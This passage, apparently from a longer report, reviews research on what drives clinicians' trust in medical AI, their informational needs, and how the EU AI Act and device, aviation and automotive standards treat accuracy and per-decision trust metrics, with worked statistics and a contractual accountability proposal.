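Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 healthcare professionals in Spain to rate 16 imagined uses of AI in medicine. The descriptions varied in eight features. Three concerned outcomes: the AI's accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis. The other five concerned the process: familiarity of the interface, explainability, consensus in the team, supervision and personalisation. These are four of the estimated effects on trust:

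| Feature | Effect |
|---|---|
| Familiar interface | 0.71 |
| Team consensus | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.63 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.10 |

A familiar interface therefore affected trust about seven times as much as accuracy did. The five process features made up 80.3% of the total effect, and the three outcome features made up 19.7%. Part of that gap arises because there were more process features, which would have made up 62.5% of the effect if all eight features had mattered equally. The average process feature still had about 2.4 times the effect of the average outcome feature.

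The professionals did give some weight to outcomes. If the percentages are shares of the summed effects, timing and prognosis together had an effect of at least 0.38, well above that of accuracy. The effect of accuracy depends on how far apart the stated accuracy figures were, since a change from 90% to 92% should matter less than one from 60% to 95%.

Relying on colleagues can be sensible if they have checked the classifier themselves. If ten doctors had each compared 100 outputs with the final diagnoses, their agreement would summarise 1,000 cases, but it would add no evidence beyond the vendor's stated accuracy if they had only read the brochure. A familiar interface is even weaker evidence, because a vendor can use the same one for a good classifier or a bad one.

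Ratings of imagined cases can't show whether people would follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones. A doctor might rate a system highly and still reject its answer when she sees the scan. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, which also used imagined consultations, acknowledges that they are less complex than real ones. Its descriptions left out whether the AI agreed with the doctor, which affects trust.

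The Spanish professionals also started with very different levels of trust. Demographic data explained only about 6% of this variation, so a hospital couldn't use it to predict which doctors might trust a classifier too much.

#### What people say when asked directly

Other healthcare professionals ranked their priorities differently. *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, drew on 6 interviews and 41 questionnaires and found that clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust. People may believe that validation should matter most and still respond more strongly to other things when they rate a system. But the two studies differed in their participants and questions, and clinical validation covers more than a stated accuracy figure.

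Patients may also have different priorities from the people who treat them. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) describes a poll in which accuracy outweighed every other feature, although a clinician's involvement also made people more willing to choose an AI-assisted visit.

Few professionals have had training that would help them interpret a trust metric. In a French survey of 1,625 health professionals and students, *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, only 90 of the 1,366 people who answered the question had received training in AI. Of those who answered a separate question, 78% wanted some. The survey was online, and people with little interest in AI may have been less likely to respond.

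Practice can make up for some of this, but it also makes people more confident whether or not the system is reliable. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports on professionals who tried an AI for planning nurses' shifts. Their attitudes did not depend on how often the AI was right. One felt more confident by the third attempt, and another said, "I'm not skeptical at all." Others distrusted the system because a planning error could eventually harm patients.

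### What Dutch clinicians and AI experts want to know

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in 2024. Both groups wanted clinicians to know which patients a model had learned from and when not to use it, but they differed on how to communicate its reliability. The experts suggested an uncertainty band that would show when the model was handling an unusual case. The clinicians wanted to know when a result was "good enough" to base a treatment on.

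An uncertainty band gives clinicians only part of what they need. Even if a patient's estimated risk of a bleed is between 4% and 12%, whether to send her home still depends on how harmful a missed bleed would be.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the same interviews, concludes that clinicians mainly want to know how to act on an output, while AI experts concentrate on performance metrics and technical characteristics. One expert thought that most doctors know a higher AUROC is better but assume it applies to every patient. That assumption is the same mistake as applying an overall error rate to a single scan.

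The clinicians' most concrete request was to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. One asked whether a model trained only on patients with stage N1 cancer would also suit a patient at stage N2 (the number describes how far the cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes). Another asked whether the developers had left out pregnant women or people with a body mass index above 30.

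Mingels and colleagues describe a misuse of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed treatment. Some users applied it to decisions about the first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. A confidence score wouldn't necessarily have revealed the mistake, because the inputs could all have looked normal.

#### Who decides when a case is out of scope?

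The experts thought it would be safest for the software to refuse cases outside its intended scope, but some clinicians preferred to decide for themselves. They were also divided about pop-up warnings, which they feared colleagues would tire of or ignore.

One clinician described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a fitter patient would respond to treatment. This is a reasonable way to explore a model, but it undermines any trust metric attached to the result. If the metric gives a 5% error rate for 70-year-olds, that figure comes from people who really were 70. An 80-year-old with the fitness of a typical 70-year-old belongs to a different group, for which the error rate may be higher or lower.

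Most of the clinicians said they couldn't assess an AI system themselves, so they had to trust developers and the institutions that approve such systems. One complained that the EU's Medical Device Regulation has no step for clinical validation. The regulation does require manufacturers to carry out a clinical evaluation, so part of the problem may be that the results don't reach the doctors who use the device.

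These interviews are a good source of questions that a trust metric should answer, but they give little evidence of how common each view is. Of the 26 clinicians invited, 18 declined, and the eight who took part all worked in academic or specialised hospitals. Mingels and colleagues also note that many of the clinicians seemed to know little about AI, which may have made it harder for them to say what they needed.

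The results may not carry over to pilots, drivers or control-room staff either. A doctor may have time to ask who was in the training data, but a driver with two seconds to react needs a warning that already accounts for that.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and the safety components of electricity and water supply. Three of its articles are directly relevant to trust metrics.

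Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime. In the instructions for use, the developer must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article doesn't define "appropriate" in numbers or prescribe a test. It directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

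Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe the known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The hospital's vendor could report that the classifier was right on 90% of scans and that blur lowers this figure to 70%. It wouldn't have to tell the doctor whether a particular patient's scan was too blurred to trust. The article also says that users must be able to interpret the output, which allows for a trust metric but doesn't require one.

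Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias. A metric that identified doubtful outputs could help with all of this. The training exercise with hotel reviews suggested that being aware of automation bias may not help on its own.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment published on 24 July 2026, which the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), changed the timetable. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components of electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The hospital's vendor would normally fall under the later date.

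Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one, on quality management. The others were still in development, so developers had no harmonised standard for measuring accuracy under Article 15.

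The articles apply to aircraft and cars only indirectly. These products remain under their own safety laws, and the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adds rules on AI to those laws. The July 2026 amendment also changed the EU's main civil aviation regulation, as the amendment's full title, quoted by Cuatrecasas, shows.

### Guidance and standards for devices, aircraft and cars

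In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One of them lists what users should be told: the intended use, performance for appropriate subgroups, the data behind the model, acceptable inputs and known limitations. The list doesn't include a reliability figure for each output. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on validating and labeling AI-enabled devices recommends confidence intervals for performance estimates.

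Such an interval describes uncertainty about the classifier's overall accuracy, while a trust metric measures uncertainty about a single result. The hospital's classifier was right on 900 of 1,000 scans, so its true accuracy is probably between 88% and 92%. Testing it on 100,000 scans would shrink the interval to a fraction of a percentage point but wouldn't help the doctor tell whether the next "no bleed" is wrong.

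The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for a metric on each decision. Its 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or teams with them. It calls for one monitor that checks whether inputs stay within the conditions the system was designed for and another that checks the confidence of its outputs. It also calls for training users to respond when either raises a warning. The paper isn't binding, but in November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

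ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Under it, the manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI from the risks of the whole vehicle, then builds an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI meets them. A carmaker could use a trust metric as one of its safety measures, but it would have to show that the metric works well enough for that purpose, including that the car can respond safely when a classification is rejected.

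DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification from 2024, gives developers a common vocabulary and guidance on choosing and using methods for estimating uncertainty in machine learning. SafeML is one of the few techniques it cites, according to Dunn and colleagues, but being cited doesn't mean a method has been certified to detect errors.

| Text | Metric for each decision | Figure for the whole system | Threshold or test method |
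|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Not required | Required | No threshold; methods left to standards |
| FDA principles | Not listed | Recommended, also for subgroups | Neither |
| EASA concept paper | Monitoring of output confidence | Expected | The applicant proposes and justifies them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Optional safety measure | Follows from the vehicle's safety requirements | The manufacturer sets and justifies them |
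| DIN SPEC 92005 | Guidance on producing one | Not its subject | No general threshold |

Of these texts, only the AI Act is binding law. The lack of a common threshold is defensible, because a 2% error rate could be excellent for sorting scans by urgency but disastrous for detecting pedestrians. Leaving the test method open is harder to defend, because two vendors could both state 90% accuracy even if one tested only sharp scans and the other included blurred ones.

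### Which requests the statistics can meet

Overall accuracy is the figure that rules most often require and the easiest to produce, but it is among the least helpful for a single decision. Seeing it hardly helped people in the income-guessing experiment by Behzad and colleagues, though it is still useful to a hospital choosing between classifiers.

Statistics can partly answer the clinicians' question about patients like theirs. The hospital can report an error rate for a group, and a distance metric can flag unusual cases. But the more closely a group resembles one patient, the fewer cases it contains. If the hospital tested the classifier on only ten children and it was right every time, the true error rate for children could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A doctor who saw only "10 out of 10", without that upper bound, might find it very reassuring.

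Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee an error rate for every individual patient without further assumptions, so "good enough" has to refer to a group or an average. Statistical methods can put an upper bound on the error rate for a group, but the hospital has to decide what bound is acceptable by judging the harm that errors would cause. It could, for example, let doctors act on an output without a second opinion if the bound for its group is below 10%. Sharp scans, with a bound of 7.1%, would then qualify, and blurred ones, with a bound of 38%, would not.

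Before a hospital switches on pop-up warnings, it can calculate how many there will be and what share will be justified. The metric in the earlier example, which rejected 150 of 1,000 outputs, 80 of them wrong, would give a doctor who reads 40 scans a day about six warnings, three of them for real errors. She might well keep reading those, but only about one in eight patients flagged by Epic's sepsis score had sepsis, and staff are more likely to start ignoring warnings that are so often wrong.

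#### Turning a metric into a commitment

Anthony Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes a way for hospitals to fill the gap that the rules leave. The developer would make three promises that the hospital can test:

- The probabilities match observed frequencies.
- The system works for a stated population and for the relevant subgroups within it.
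- Its uncertainty rises when inputs differ from the training data.

Each promise would come with required evidence, someone to verify it and a definition of a breach. Kelly acknowledges that many of the metrics have no accepted threshold. He suggests comparing each one with its value when the hospital installed the system, so that a statistically significant rise in calibration error, for example, could lead to a review or suspension of the system.

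This is more useful than a single accuracy figure because it shows the hospital what to check and when to act, but detecting a change can still be slow. Suppose the classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 13% and the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the hospital would need about 670 new scans with confirmed diagnoses, which would take about five weeks at 20 a day. The same check would take nearly a year for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients.

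A developer may also be unable to keep the third promise, because a classifier's features for unfamiliar inputs can resemble those for familiar ones, as they did for dogs and cats. The contract would need to list the changes the developer has tested, such as a new scanner or younger patients, and require a new test for any others.
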